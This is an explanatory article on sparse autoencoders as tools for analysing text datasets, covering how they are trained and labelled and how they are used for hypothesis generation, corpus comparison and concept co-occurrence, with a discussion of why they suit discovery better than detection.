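# Sparse autoencoders as tools for generating hypotheses and analysing datasets

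## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it turns text into named concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a vector (a list of numbers) from inside a language model and rewrites it as another list in which almost every entry is zero. The few nonzero entries tend to track things a person can name, such as a mention of dogs or a question put directly to the reader. Researchers first trained SAEs on language models to find out how the models work. More recently, some have used SAEs to study text itself. They run thousands of headlines, speeches or chatbot replies through an SAE and look for entries that are nonzero more often in one group of texts than in another, or that correlate with an outcome such as clicks. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to list the concepts beforehand.

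### From text to numbers

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and researchers loosely call a single position in the vector a neuron. An embedding model converts a whole text, such as a headline or a speech, into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This vector is called a dense embedding because nearly all of its entries are nonzero. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a common choice, returns 1,536 numbers regardless of the text's length.

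These vectors hold a lot of information, spread across combinations of entries. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest superposition as the explanation. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept, which works because only a few concepts are present at any one time. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the same account of embeddings, in which each concept is spread over many entries and each entry takes part in many concepts. Getting numbers that people can interpret therefore requires finding these combinations.

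### The network and its training

An SAE learns those combinations from examples. Let $x$ be the input vector, with $D$ entries, and let the SAE have $M$ latents, a latent being one entry of its output. (Papers also say "feature" or "neuron" for this.) The encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}))$$

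$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

$W_{enc}$ is a table of weights with one row per latent, and each row yields that latent's score for the input. The $b$ terms are fixed offsets. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative score that survives. On the way back, each latent owns one column of $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in the original space. The decoder multiplies the columns of the active latents by their activations and adds them up. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the reconstruction loss small:

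$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

This is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. No human labels enter at any point.

An older variant does without TopK and puts the pressure towards zero into the loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The added term is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all activations, and a larger $\lambda$ produces more zeros. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs this way. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) why they preferred TopK. The L1 penalty shrinks every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. It also controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so $\lambda$ has to be tuned by trial and error, whereas $k$ sets that number directly. In their tests, TopK also reconstructed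 better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity.

For example, suppose an SAE with eight latents and $k = 3$, trained on restaurant reviews, is given the review "Cheap cocktails, but the waiter was rude and we won't be back." The encoder scores the eight latents at 0.2, 2.1, −0.4, 0.1, 1.4, 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. TopK keeps the second, fifth and seventh, so the code is (0, 2.1, 0, 0, 1.4, 0, 0.9, 0). Someone who looks through other reviews finds that the second latent is active where customers complain about staff, the fifth where they mention low prices, and the seventh where they write about coming back or staying away. With the latents named this way, the code represents the review as three concepts, each with a strength.

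Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why the latents might be readable: a whole dataset may span very many concepts, while a single sentence contains only a few. If the network can use only three latents per review, it can reconstruct the reviews better when each latent represents something that recurs across them. This is a reason to expect readable latents, but not proof. Low reconstruction loss alone does not make an SAE useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning latents densely across the space, but would be of no interest.

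The choice of $M$ and $k$ decides how fine the concepts are. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Yelp reviews. With 16 latents, 4 of them active per review, one latent might respond to any mention of price. With 32 latents, there may be one for high prices and another for low ones. If 8 of the 32 can be active, some latents may capture niche properties such as the number of exclamation marks. Splitting a broad concept into narrower ones is a problem when the broad one is what matters. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, counter this by training nested SAEs of increasing size together, so that the first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own and stay general.

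In large SAEs, many latents also stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died this way without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, partly by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), traces the problem to sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field described in 1997. The aim is to find a set of directions such that every data point is a sum of just a few of them. In the early 2010s researchers trained SAEs on images and got latents for edges. Work on language models grew quickly in 2023, with the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and another by Bricken and colleagues.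 Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. Anthropic's summary of that work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, reports that separate latents stood for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, and that a human evaluator who did not know which was which rated the latents far more interpretable than the neurons. By mid-2024 Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. That August O'Neill and colleagues moved the method from the activations of single tokens to embeddings of whole texts, using about 425,000 abstracts of papers in astrophysics and machine learning.

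### Two routes from documents to latents

Analysts who want to study a collection of documents can start from either kind of vector.

The first route, which follows O'Neill and colleagues, is to train a new SAE on the collection itself. Movva and colleagues compute a dense embedding of every text and fit a TopK SAE to those embeddings, which gives a table with one row per text and one column per latent. Because the SAE only has to cover what people write about in one corpus, it can be small, usually about a thousand latents or fewer. Movva and colleagues used 32 latents for one set of Wikipedia articles, 1,024 for 200,000 Yelp reviews and 4,096, their largest number, for 114,000 excerpts from speeches in the US Congress. *HypotheSAEs*, the software guide by Movva, Peng and colleagues, suggests 64 latents for about 1,000 texts, 256 for 10,000 and 1,024 for 100,000. It also advises splitting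 texts of more than roughly 500 words into chunks, since long documents make the latents hard to interpret.

On the congressional speeches, the whole procedure took only 18 minutes with one graphics card and $1.29 in language-model fees, most of it for checking labels. According to the software guide, a run on 20,000 reviews takes about two minutes on a laptop and costs about 40 cents. Testing the hypotheses costs more than generating them. Checking 20 hypotheses against 2,000 new reviews takes 40,000 language-model judgements, which cost about $3.50.

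The second route is to use a large SAE already trained on a language model's activations. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass each document through a reader model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then feed the activations at layer 50 into an SAE from Goodfire and record its output. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, so a single reader can be used to compare the output of any number of other models. This SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 came with descriptions.

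It also produces a separate code for every token, and these have to become one vector per document. Jiang and colleagues use max-pooling: for each latent they take its highest activation anywhere in the text. With $a_{t,i}$ for the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$, the document's value is

$$v_i = \max_t a_{t,i}$$

The vector of all these values is the document's SAE embedding. Suppose a latent for dogs reaches 3.0 on a single token of a 300-token letter and is zero elsewhere. Max-pooling gives 3.0, while averaging would give 0.01, nearly erasing the signal. Max-pooling is somewhat sensitive to length, because adding tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it. Long documents will therefore tend to have more active latents than short ones.

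For many purposes, whether a latent activates matters more than how strongly. In those cases, Jiang and colleagues binarise the embedding, replacing each value with a yes or a no, so the SAE tags text with tens of thousands of concepts in one pass. They then compare datasets by the share of documents that have a given tag, counting a document only if more than one of its tokens activates the latent.

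Running every text through a model with 70 billion parameters takes more computation than producing a dense embedding, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and the service they used accepted at most 2,048 tokens per text. But nothing needs to be trained, and the stored embeddings can be reused for every later question. In their comparison, having a language model read the texts to find differences between datasets used two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE method. Results were worse when they repeated their tests with SAEs for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, and the version with about 16,000 latents often had no latent for the thing they were looking for. For instance, none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic", so it could not pick out the Croatian texts in the test.

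For a small dataset, it is better to use an SAE that has already been trained, because a new one has to learn its concepts from the corpus and will not learn many from a few hundred texts. Even with about 14,000 headlines, Movva and colleagues gained nothing from a larger SAE, and they suspect a shortage of data. Training a new SAE makes more sense with tens of thousands of texts from a specialised field, since its latents will represent the distinctions that matter there. The Goodfire SAE was trained on a million chatbot conversations, and in retrieval tests it did best on similar material.

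### Naming the latents and scoring the names

The latents of a trained SAE have no names, and there are thousands or millions of them, too many to name by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline that uses language models to name them, and Jiang and colleagues follow their approach. They show a model ten texts that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ten that do not. They then ask for the most specific property that the first ten share and the others lack, and use the answer as the latent's label.

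The choice of examples shapes the label. Movva and colleagues contrast ten texts that activate the latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly, reasoning that near misses require a more precise description than unrelated texts do. Showing only the strongest examples can make a label too narrow. On a small set of Wikipedia articles, a latent for European leaders might be labelled "articles about Napoleon". Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from earlier work that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" still received a high score.

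Researchers therefore score labels for fidelity, meaning how well the label predicts when the latent is active. A second language model reads fresh texts, sees only the label, and decides whether each text contains the concept. Recall is low if the latent is often active on texts without the concept, and precision is low if the concept often appears in texts where the latent is inactive. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either one is low. Movva and colleagues generate three candidate labels per latent, score each on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and keep the best. The labels they kept had an average F1 of 0.84. When they skipped the SAE and labelled single entries of the dense embedding in the same way, the average was 0.55, which shows how much harder those entries are to interpret.

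In another scoring scheme, O'Neill and colleagues ask the second model for a confidence rating and correlate it with the actual activations. The median correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for machine-learning abstracts and from 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses two scores from the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. Detection requires the model to identify whole passages that activate the latent, while fuzzing requires it to find the particular tokens.

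Fidelity matters because analysts draw their conclusions from the label rather than the latent. In one experiment, Movva and colleagues wrote ten labels for each of 20 latents that predicted Yelp ratings. The best label for one latent was about disputes over billing or refunds, and the presence of that concept explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The worst label for the same latent, about managers trying to deal with a complaint, explained almost none. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that labels can generalise poorly to unseen texts, so even a good fidelity score doesn't guarantee that a label will fit new material.

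A label becomes a hypothesis when someone claims that its concept predicts an outcome or is more common in one corpus than in another. The fair test uses held-out data, texts that the analyst set aside while forming the hypotheses. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text shows a stated concept, checks these texts using only the wording of the hypothesis, without the SAE. When the outcome has two values, such as Republican or Democrat, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

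## Procedures for predicting labels, comparing corpora and finding correlations

Both routes produce the same kind of table of documents and latents, which an analyst can use for three tasks. If every document has an outcome, such as a star rating, the analyst can look for latents that predict it. With two collections and no outcome, the analyst can look for latents that are active more often in one than in the other. With a single collection, the analyst can look for latents that tend to be active in the same documents. Researchers have developed a full procedure for each task, and each procedure ends with an LLM judge checking the texts for the stated concept.

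### Predicting a label

HypotheSAEs, the procedure by Movva and colleagues, takes a set of texts, a target variable and a number $H$, and returns $H$ plain-language concepts that should predict the target. The target can be a yes-or-no label or a number. For a label with several values, the analyst runs the procedure once per value, setting that value against all the others. The procedure also works on pairs of texts, such as the different headlines that the news site Upworthy showed readers for the same article. Movva and colleagues subtract one headline's activations from the other's to predict which of the two drew more clicks.

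The analyst first divides the texts into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and held-out data for the final test. Upworthy used some headlines in more than one experiment, and a long speech in Congress becomes several excerpts, so Movva and colleagues kept identical headlines, and all the excerpts of one speech, in the same set. Otherwise the final test would have included some texts that had helped to form the hypotheses.

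The software guide by Movva and colleagues recommends first fitting a simple linear regression from the dense embeddings to the target as a quick check. If the embeddings cannot predict the target on held-out texts at all, the SAE probably won't yield any predictive features either, since the embeddings are its only input.

The next step is to train the SAE without using the target. Movva and colleagues use the target only afterwards, to choose the SAE's size. They try several values of $M$ and $k$ and keep the combination whose best $H$ latents predict the target most accurately on the validation set. For headlines, they use two SAEs, one with 256 latents and one with 32, and select from all 288 latents so that both broad and narrow concepts are candidates.

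To select latents, they fit a regression with an L1 penalty, known as the Lasso. Let $Z$ be the table of activations for $N$ texts, $y$ the list of target values, and $\beta$ a list with one coefficient per latent. The Lasso finds the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is the L1 penalty used in older SAEs, applied here to the coefficients, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents in the model. The program uses binary search to find a $\lambda$ that leaves exactly $H$ nonzero coefficients. For a yes-or-no target, it replaces the squared error with the usual logistic regression loss.

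A simpler method, which the software also offers, is to take the $H$ latents that correlate most strongly with the target, but these can be redundant. If five latents all respond to rude waiters, all five may correlate strongly with low ratings. The Lasso reduces this redundancy because a second such latent adds little to the prediction once the first is included, though the final list for Yelp still had several concepts about staff behaviour. The software can also rank latents by separation score, which is the average target value among the texts that activate a latent most strongly minus the average among texts where it is inactive. This score favours large effects, even rare ones. The guide lists correlation as the default in one place and separation score in another, so it is safer to set the method explicitly.

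A language model then writes three labels for each chosen latent, based on texts that activate it strongly and weakly, and the label with the highest fidelity becomes the hypothesis. The analyst has to decide what counts as "strongly", which Movva and colleagues describe as a judgement call that depends on the analyst's needs. They normally draw these texts from the top tenth of a latent's positive activations. For a collection of congressional bills, they used the top half because they wanted labels about as broad as the topics in that dataset.

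In the last step, an LLM judge reads every held-out text and answers yes (1) or no (0) for each of the $H$ concepts, with instructions to answer no when uncertain. Movva and colleagues then regress the target on all $H$ concepts together, so that each coefficient controls for the other concepts, and count the coefficients that are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

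The selection step works with latents and the test works with concepts, so something has to connect the two. Movva and colleagues prove a bound for targets that lie between 0 and 1. Let $S_{latent}$ be the difference in the average target between texts where the latent is active and texts where it is not, ignoring the sign, and let $S_{concept}$ be the same for texts with and without the concept. Then

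$$\lvert S_{concept} - S_{latent} \rvert \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the share of texts without the concept or the share where the latent is inactive, whichever is smaller. Since most latents and concepts are rare, $p_0$ is close to 1. Suppose a latent separates the target by 0.30 and its label has precision and recall of 0.9. The concept must then separate it by about 0.20 or more. For small effects the guarantee is worthless. On headlines, all but one of the concepts that passed the final test had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, and a precision of 0.8 already allows an error of 0.20. The bound gives a reason to look for predictive latents with faithful labels, but it cannot replace the test on held-out text.

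The judge could also do the searching, by checking every text for every possible concept. For 200,000 reviews and 1,024 concepts, this would take about 205 million judgements and cost roughly $18,000 at the prices in the software guide. With the SAE, the judge only has to check for the few selected concepts.

When the hypotheses predict poorly, the analyst can find which step loses predictive information by predicting the target separately from the dense embeddings, all the latents, the $H$ selected latents and the judge's answers. A drop in performance between the embeddings and the full set of latents suggests that the SAE or the dataset is too small. If performance drops between the full set and the selected latents, $H$ may be too low. A drop between the selected latents and the judge's answers suggests poor labels, errors by the judge, or information lost because a yes or no carries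 less than an activation.

### Predicting within subgroups

A latent that predicts the target across a whole corpus may do so for an uninteresting reason. Mentioning national parks predicts a speaker's party in the US Congress, but only because public land is unevenly spread across the states. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) use this example in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* to argue that researchers should be able to look for differences that hold within subgroups. They keep the SAE and the labelling unchanged but modify the selection step. The analyst names a covariate, such as whether a speech discusses policy or only procedure, to divide the corpus into groups.

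One of their methods subtracts the group's average from every activation and every target value, then runs the Lasso on what is left. It also gives documents from small groups more weight, so that large groups don't dominate the result. This works if the difference has the same direction in every group. If one party talks more about a topic before 2011 and the other party does so afterwards, the two effects can cancel. To handle this, Xu and colleagues add a column for each latent that multiplies its activation by the covariate, so the latent's effect can be stronger or reversed within one group. With a single covariate, this roughly doubles the number of columns, and the new columns are even sparser than the original ones.

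In tests with planted answers, Xu and colleagues found that each method beat the ordinary Lasso in the situation it was designed for but not in the other. Neither method can identify which covariate matters, so someone who knows the subject has to specify it. A covariate that nobody thought of can still produce misleading hypotheses.

### Comparing corpora

The corpus comparison by Jiang and colleagues needs no target variable. It takes a target corpus, one or more other corpora and a pretrained SAE, and produces a list of at most ten differences described in plain language, each with a measured size.

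For each latent $i$, the program computes $f_i$, the share of documents in a corpus where the latent is active. With a target corpus $T$ and other corpora $O_1, O_2, \dots$, the latent's score is

$$d_i = f_i(T) - \max_j f_i(O_j)$$

With only one other corpus, this score is the latent's frequency in the target minus its frequency in the other corpus. With several, a latent scores high only if it is active more often in the target than in all the others. The score is therefore suited to finding what is peculiar to one model among ten, but not to finding a trait that two of the ten share.

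Jiang and colleagues discard differences below 0.03 and keep at most the 200 largest. Their SAE's original labels describe its behaviour on chatbot conversations and are sometimes poor, so a language model relabels the remaining latents using documents from the corpora under study. The model then receives each latent's new description, a document that activates the latent, a document that does not, and the size of the difference. It also receives the analyst's question, "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" Jiang and colleagues instruct it to ignore latents whose descriptions do not fit the marked tokens and to write distinct hypotheses. Each hypothesis must describe a text without naming the model that wrote it, so that a judge can apply it to any document. An LLM judge then checks each hypothesis against every document in every corpus, and Jiang and colleagues accept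 it if its frequency differs between corpora by more than one percentage point.

The summary is the least transparent part, because a language model decides which differences are interesting and may omit a large one. The analyst's main decision is which corpora to compare, because subtraction does not separate differences in style from differences in subject. Jiang and colleagues gave all the chatbots they compared the same prompts, which removed differences in what users asked about.

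In an invented example, chatbots X, Y and Z each answer the same 1,000 prompts, and an analyst wants to know what is unique to X. The table gives the number of replies in which each latent is active.

| Label of the latent (invented) | X | Y | Z | Score for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of further help | 620 | 180 | 240 | 0.38 |
| Polite closing phrases | 540 | 150 | 230 | 0.31 |
| Warnings about medical advice | 70 | 50 | 45 | 0.02 |
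| Recipes | 90 | 88 | 91 | −0.001 |
| Tables | 300 | 40 | 310 | −0.01 |

Only the latents for offers of help and closing phrases exceed the threshold of 0.03. Tables are excluded because Z uses them as often as X does, although they would have seemed peculiar to X in a comparison with Y alone, where the difference is 0.26. Since the two remaining latents activate on mostly the same closing lines, the summarising model merges them into one hypothesis, that the reply ends by offering further help. The judge then reads all 3,000 replies and finds such an offer in 590 from X, 210 from Y and 260 from Z. The verified difference between X and Z is 33 percentage points, slightly less than the 38 estimated from the latent.

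### Finding concepts that occur together

The third procedure, also by Jiang and colleagues, searches a single corpus for pairs of concepts that appear in the same documents more often than expected. Such a pair can reveal an accident of how the corpus was assembled or a bias, such as an association between offensive language and mentions of a particular group. When the corpus consists of prompts and responses, the analyst can also pair latents from the prompts with latents from the responses.

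Counting shared documents is not enough, since two very common concepts will share many documents by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed overlap with the overlap to expect if the two were independent. Let $P(i)$ be the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ the share in which both $i$ and $j$ are. Then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

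PMI has no fixed upper limit and tends to be highest for rare events. Jiang and colleagues use a normalised version, NPMI, which divides it by the largest value it could take for that amount of overlap:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

NPMI lies between −1 and 1. It is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that are only ever active together. If two latents are never active together, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which the textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* gives as minus infinity. NPMI is set to −1 in that case. Normalising doesn't fully solve the problem of rare events. Two latents that are active only in the same single document score 1, so it makes sense to drop very rare latents before computing NPMI.

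Among the 1,000 invented replies from X, a latent for Polish text might be active in 50, a latent for emoji in 80, and both in 40. If the two latents were independent, we would expect them to share 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 4 replies. With natural logarithms, PMI is log(0.04 / 0.004) = 2.30, and dividing by −log 0.04 = 3.22 gives an NPMI of 0.72. The emoji and recipe latents share 8 replies, compared with 7.2 expected by chance, so their NPMI is only 0.02.

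Now suppose another latent, for Polish names and places, is active in 45 replies, 42 of them in Polish. Its NPMI with Polish text is 0.92, well above the score for the pair with emoji, but the analyst learns nothing new from it. Most high scores are like this because related concepts tend to appear together. The labelled latents of the Goodfire SAE form about 1.9 billion pairs, and the obvious ones would make the rest hard to find. Jiang and colleagues therefore compute a dense embedding of each label and discard pairs whose labels are similar. On real datasets they looked at pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

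The filter removes pairs whose labels are similar in meaning, on the assumption that their correlation is unsurprising, but this can also remove pairs that matter. For example, an auditor would want to know if a dataset mentions immigrants mainly in connection with crimes by immigrants, but the two labels are so alike that the filter may well remove the pair. The filter also depends on good labels, since an obvious pair gets through if one of its labels is wrong. Jiang and colleagues use further filters to remove some other uninteresting pairs. A language model removes latents that concern only grammar or formatting. On real data, they can also remove pairs that are mostly active on the same token or on neighbouring ones, since such latents often stand for the same thing under different labels or respond to the same rare token.

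A person then reads the top pairs and texts in which both latents are active, and decides what broader concepts might explain them. This takes more manual work than the other two procedures. In a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, latents for questions and answers correlated with latents for software because the texts that activated both were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

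To check the pairs, Jiang and colleagues have a language model write a new label for each latent separately. A judge then marks whether each concept is present in 1,000 of the 5,000 documents, a sample limited by cost, and they recompute NPMI from these marks. In the invented case, the judge might find Polish in 48 replies, emoji in 95 and both in 41. The verified NPMI is 0.69, so the correlation holds. NPMI is the same in both directions, but 85% of the Polish replies contain emoji, while only 43% of the replies with emoji are in Polish. Jiang and colleagues considered ranking pairs by the larger of these two shares but decided against it, mainly because too many pairs scored high. The larger share also ignores how common each latent is, so a latent that is active in nearly every document would appear correlated with every other latent.

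### Why the last step leaves the latents out

A hypothesis is a claim about texts, such as that replies in Polish tend to contain emoji. The latent labelled "emoji" may miss some emoji and respond to a few other things, and the analyst cannot see this from the label. A judge given only the wording of the hypothesis tests the claim directly. In the invented example, the judge found emoji in 95 replies, while the latent was active in 80. The hypothesis is about emoji, so the relevant count is 95. If the label had been plainly wrong, the correlation would probably have disappeared when the judge checked the texts.

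Once the hypothesis is in words, other people can test it on new texts without the SAE or the reader model, using a different language model or human readers. The latents serve to find hypotheses, so a bad latent can waste a place on the list but cannot make a false hypothesis pass. Missing a concept is harder to repair, because if no latent responds to the concept, the procedure never proposes it and the judge never tests it.

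The results depend on the judge and its instructions. For corpus comparisons, Jiang and colleagues tell the judge to answer no when unsure. For correlations, they tell it to count a concept as present even if the text is only related to that concept, which will tend to give higher counts. Frequencies from the two procedures are therefore not directly comparable.

The procedures also differ in which texts the judge reads. Movva and colleagues give it held-out texts, while in both procedures by Jiang and colleagues it reads documents from the collection that produced the hypotheses. Reading the same documents exposes wrong labels but protects much less against chance, because the search picked the largest differences out of tens of thousands. If a concept occurs in 10% of texts in general, the difference between two independent samples of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.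 A verified difference of 33 points is far larger than that, but one just above the one-point threshold could easily be noise. An analyst who cares about small differences can form the hypotheses on half of the documents and have the judge read the other half.

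## Theoretical arguments that SAEs suit discovery better than detection

The procedures above use SAEs to find concepts that nobody named in advance. Most published comparisons between SAEs and simpler tools start from a concept that the researchers already have, and SAEs have done worse in most of these. Peng and colleagues argue that these are different tasks, and that poor results with known concepts are little evidence of how well SAEs find unknown ones.

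### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In detection, someone supplies a concept, such as "mentions dogs", and the tool decides whether it applies to a text. In steering, someone supplies a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changes a language model's activations to make that concept appear in its output. The concept is an input to both tasks but an output of hypothesis generation, where an analyst supplies data such as headlines and click counts and gets back a concept such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

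Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it is the one that answers the question. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing beforehand that it predicts clicks.

Their other example of discovery comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. Experiments that intervened on the model confirmed this. It would have been hard to guess in advance that "rabbit" was the concept to look for.

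### The defeats that prompted the argument

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE version, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those.

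One study tested what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, it used validation data to select the best of five ordinary methods, then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly.

Probes on a short list of meaningful latents gave no advantage on average in any of the four harder conditions where the researchers had more hope for them: very few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test texts of a different kind from the training texts. A probe on thousands of dense numbers can fit accidental patterns in a small or faulty dataset, and the researchers thought using only a few latents might protect against that. In one task, spotting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, a single latent reached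 an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per task. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Difference in means, a very simple method, was among the best detectors. It subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it, and scores a new text by how far its activations point in the resulting direction. The training set had only 144 examples per concept. For steering, telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning.

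Some of the steering gap has since closed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to choose and label the latents, and came close to the performance of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. This suggests that badly chosen or badly labelled latents caused part of the earlier gap. But only someone who already has the concept can provide this supervision.

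At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe had an almost perfect AUC of 0.999 on these new prompts. Single SAE latents did much worse. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. In 2025, after this and other negative results, the team stopped prioritising fundamental research on SAEs. They had still found SAEs helpful for debugging their own datasets, and they counted hypothesis generation about labelled texts among a few promising signs.

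The large laboratories have since moved further in this direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems they could try to solve directly. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, and now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

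Some of the interest in finding the unexpected has shifted to newer tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, so a person can read sentences instead of a list of latents. SAE research has continued. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), members of the company's fellows programme present a new SAE variant and describe SAEs as a valuable tool. All these decisions were about understanding and monitoring models, so they are weak evidence either way about using SAEs to study collections of text.

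### Why the original numbers win when labels exist

An SAE computes its code $z$ from an activation vector $x$, and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $z$. Whatever a classifier can do with $z$, another classifier could do with $x$ by running the encoder first. For any label $y$, therefore,

$$I(y;\hat{x}) \le I(y;z) \le I(y;x)$$

where $I(y;x)$ is the mutual information, meaning how much knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $y$. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason for the defeats in detection: the reconstruction holds less information than the original. For a particular label the loss may be zero, if the SAE happens to discard only irrelevant things, but there can never be a gain.

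Using an SAE's output can make predictions less accurate. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Movva and colleagues found that on headlines, a predictor using all 288 latents had an AUC 0.08 lower than one using the dense embeddings. On reviews and congressional speeches, using all the latents lowered the AUC little or not at all.

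The inequality applies to the best possible classifier, which nobody can train on a finite dataset. With few examples, a code that discards information can still help if most of that information is irrelevant to the task. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) explain that they expected SAE probes to do worse with ample data but hoped for this kind of benefit in the hard conditions, which the experiments did not find.

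None of this helps an analyst who has no label for the concept. Given headlines and clicks, the analyst can fit a good predictor to the dense embeddings, but will get 1,536 coefficients, none of which has a meaning a person could state. The difference in means requires texts with and without the concept, so somebody has to think of the concept first. An SAE supplies several hundred or several thousand candidate concepts, and checking which of them correlate with clicks takes little computation. Used this way, an SAE competes more with topic models, to which it is mathematically related, than with classifiers.

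Mistakes also matter less in discovery than in detection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 headlines ask a question, and that 60% of those beat a rival headline, against 50% of the rest. The difference in win rate, or separation, is 0.10. Suppose also that a latent is active on only 50 of the 100 questions and on no other headlines. It is a poor detector of questions because it misses half of them. But if the missed questions win as often as the others, 60% of the headlines with an active latent win, against 50.5% of those without, so the latent still has a separation of 0.095. The estimate is noisier because the sample is smaller, but an analyst could well notice the latent and label it "asks a question". A judge would then check all 1,000 headlines for questions, including those the latent missed.

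The judge's check can also expose an unreliable latent before anyone relies on it. Peng and colleagues point out that in detection and steering, an unreliable latent harms the result directly.

### From a predictive latent to a predictive concept

The example assumed that the latent's errors had nothing to do with the outcome. The bound by Movva and colleagues from the previous section, their Proposition 3.1, covers the worst case. It guarantees the concept at least the latent's separation score minus a fidelity gap $\delta$:

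$$S_{concept} \ge S_{latent} - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{p_0}$$

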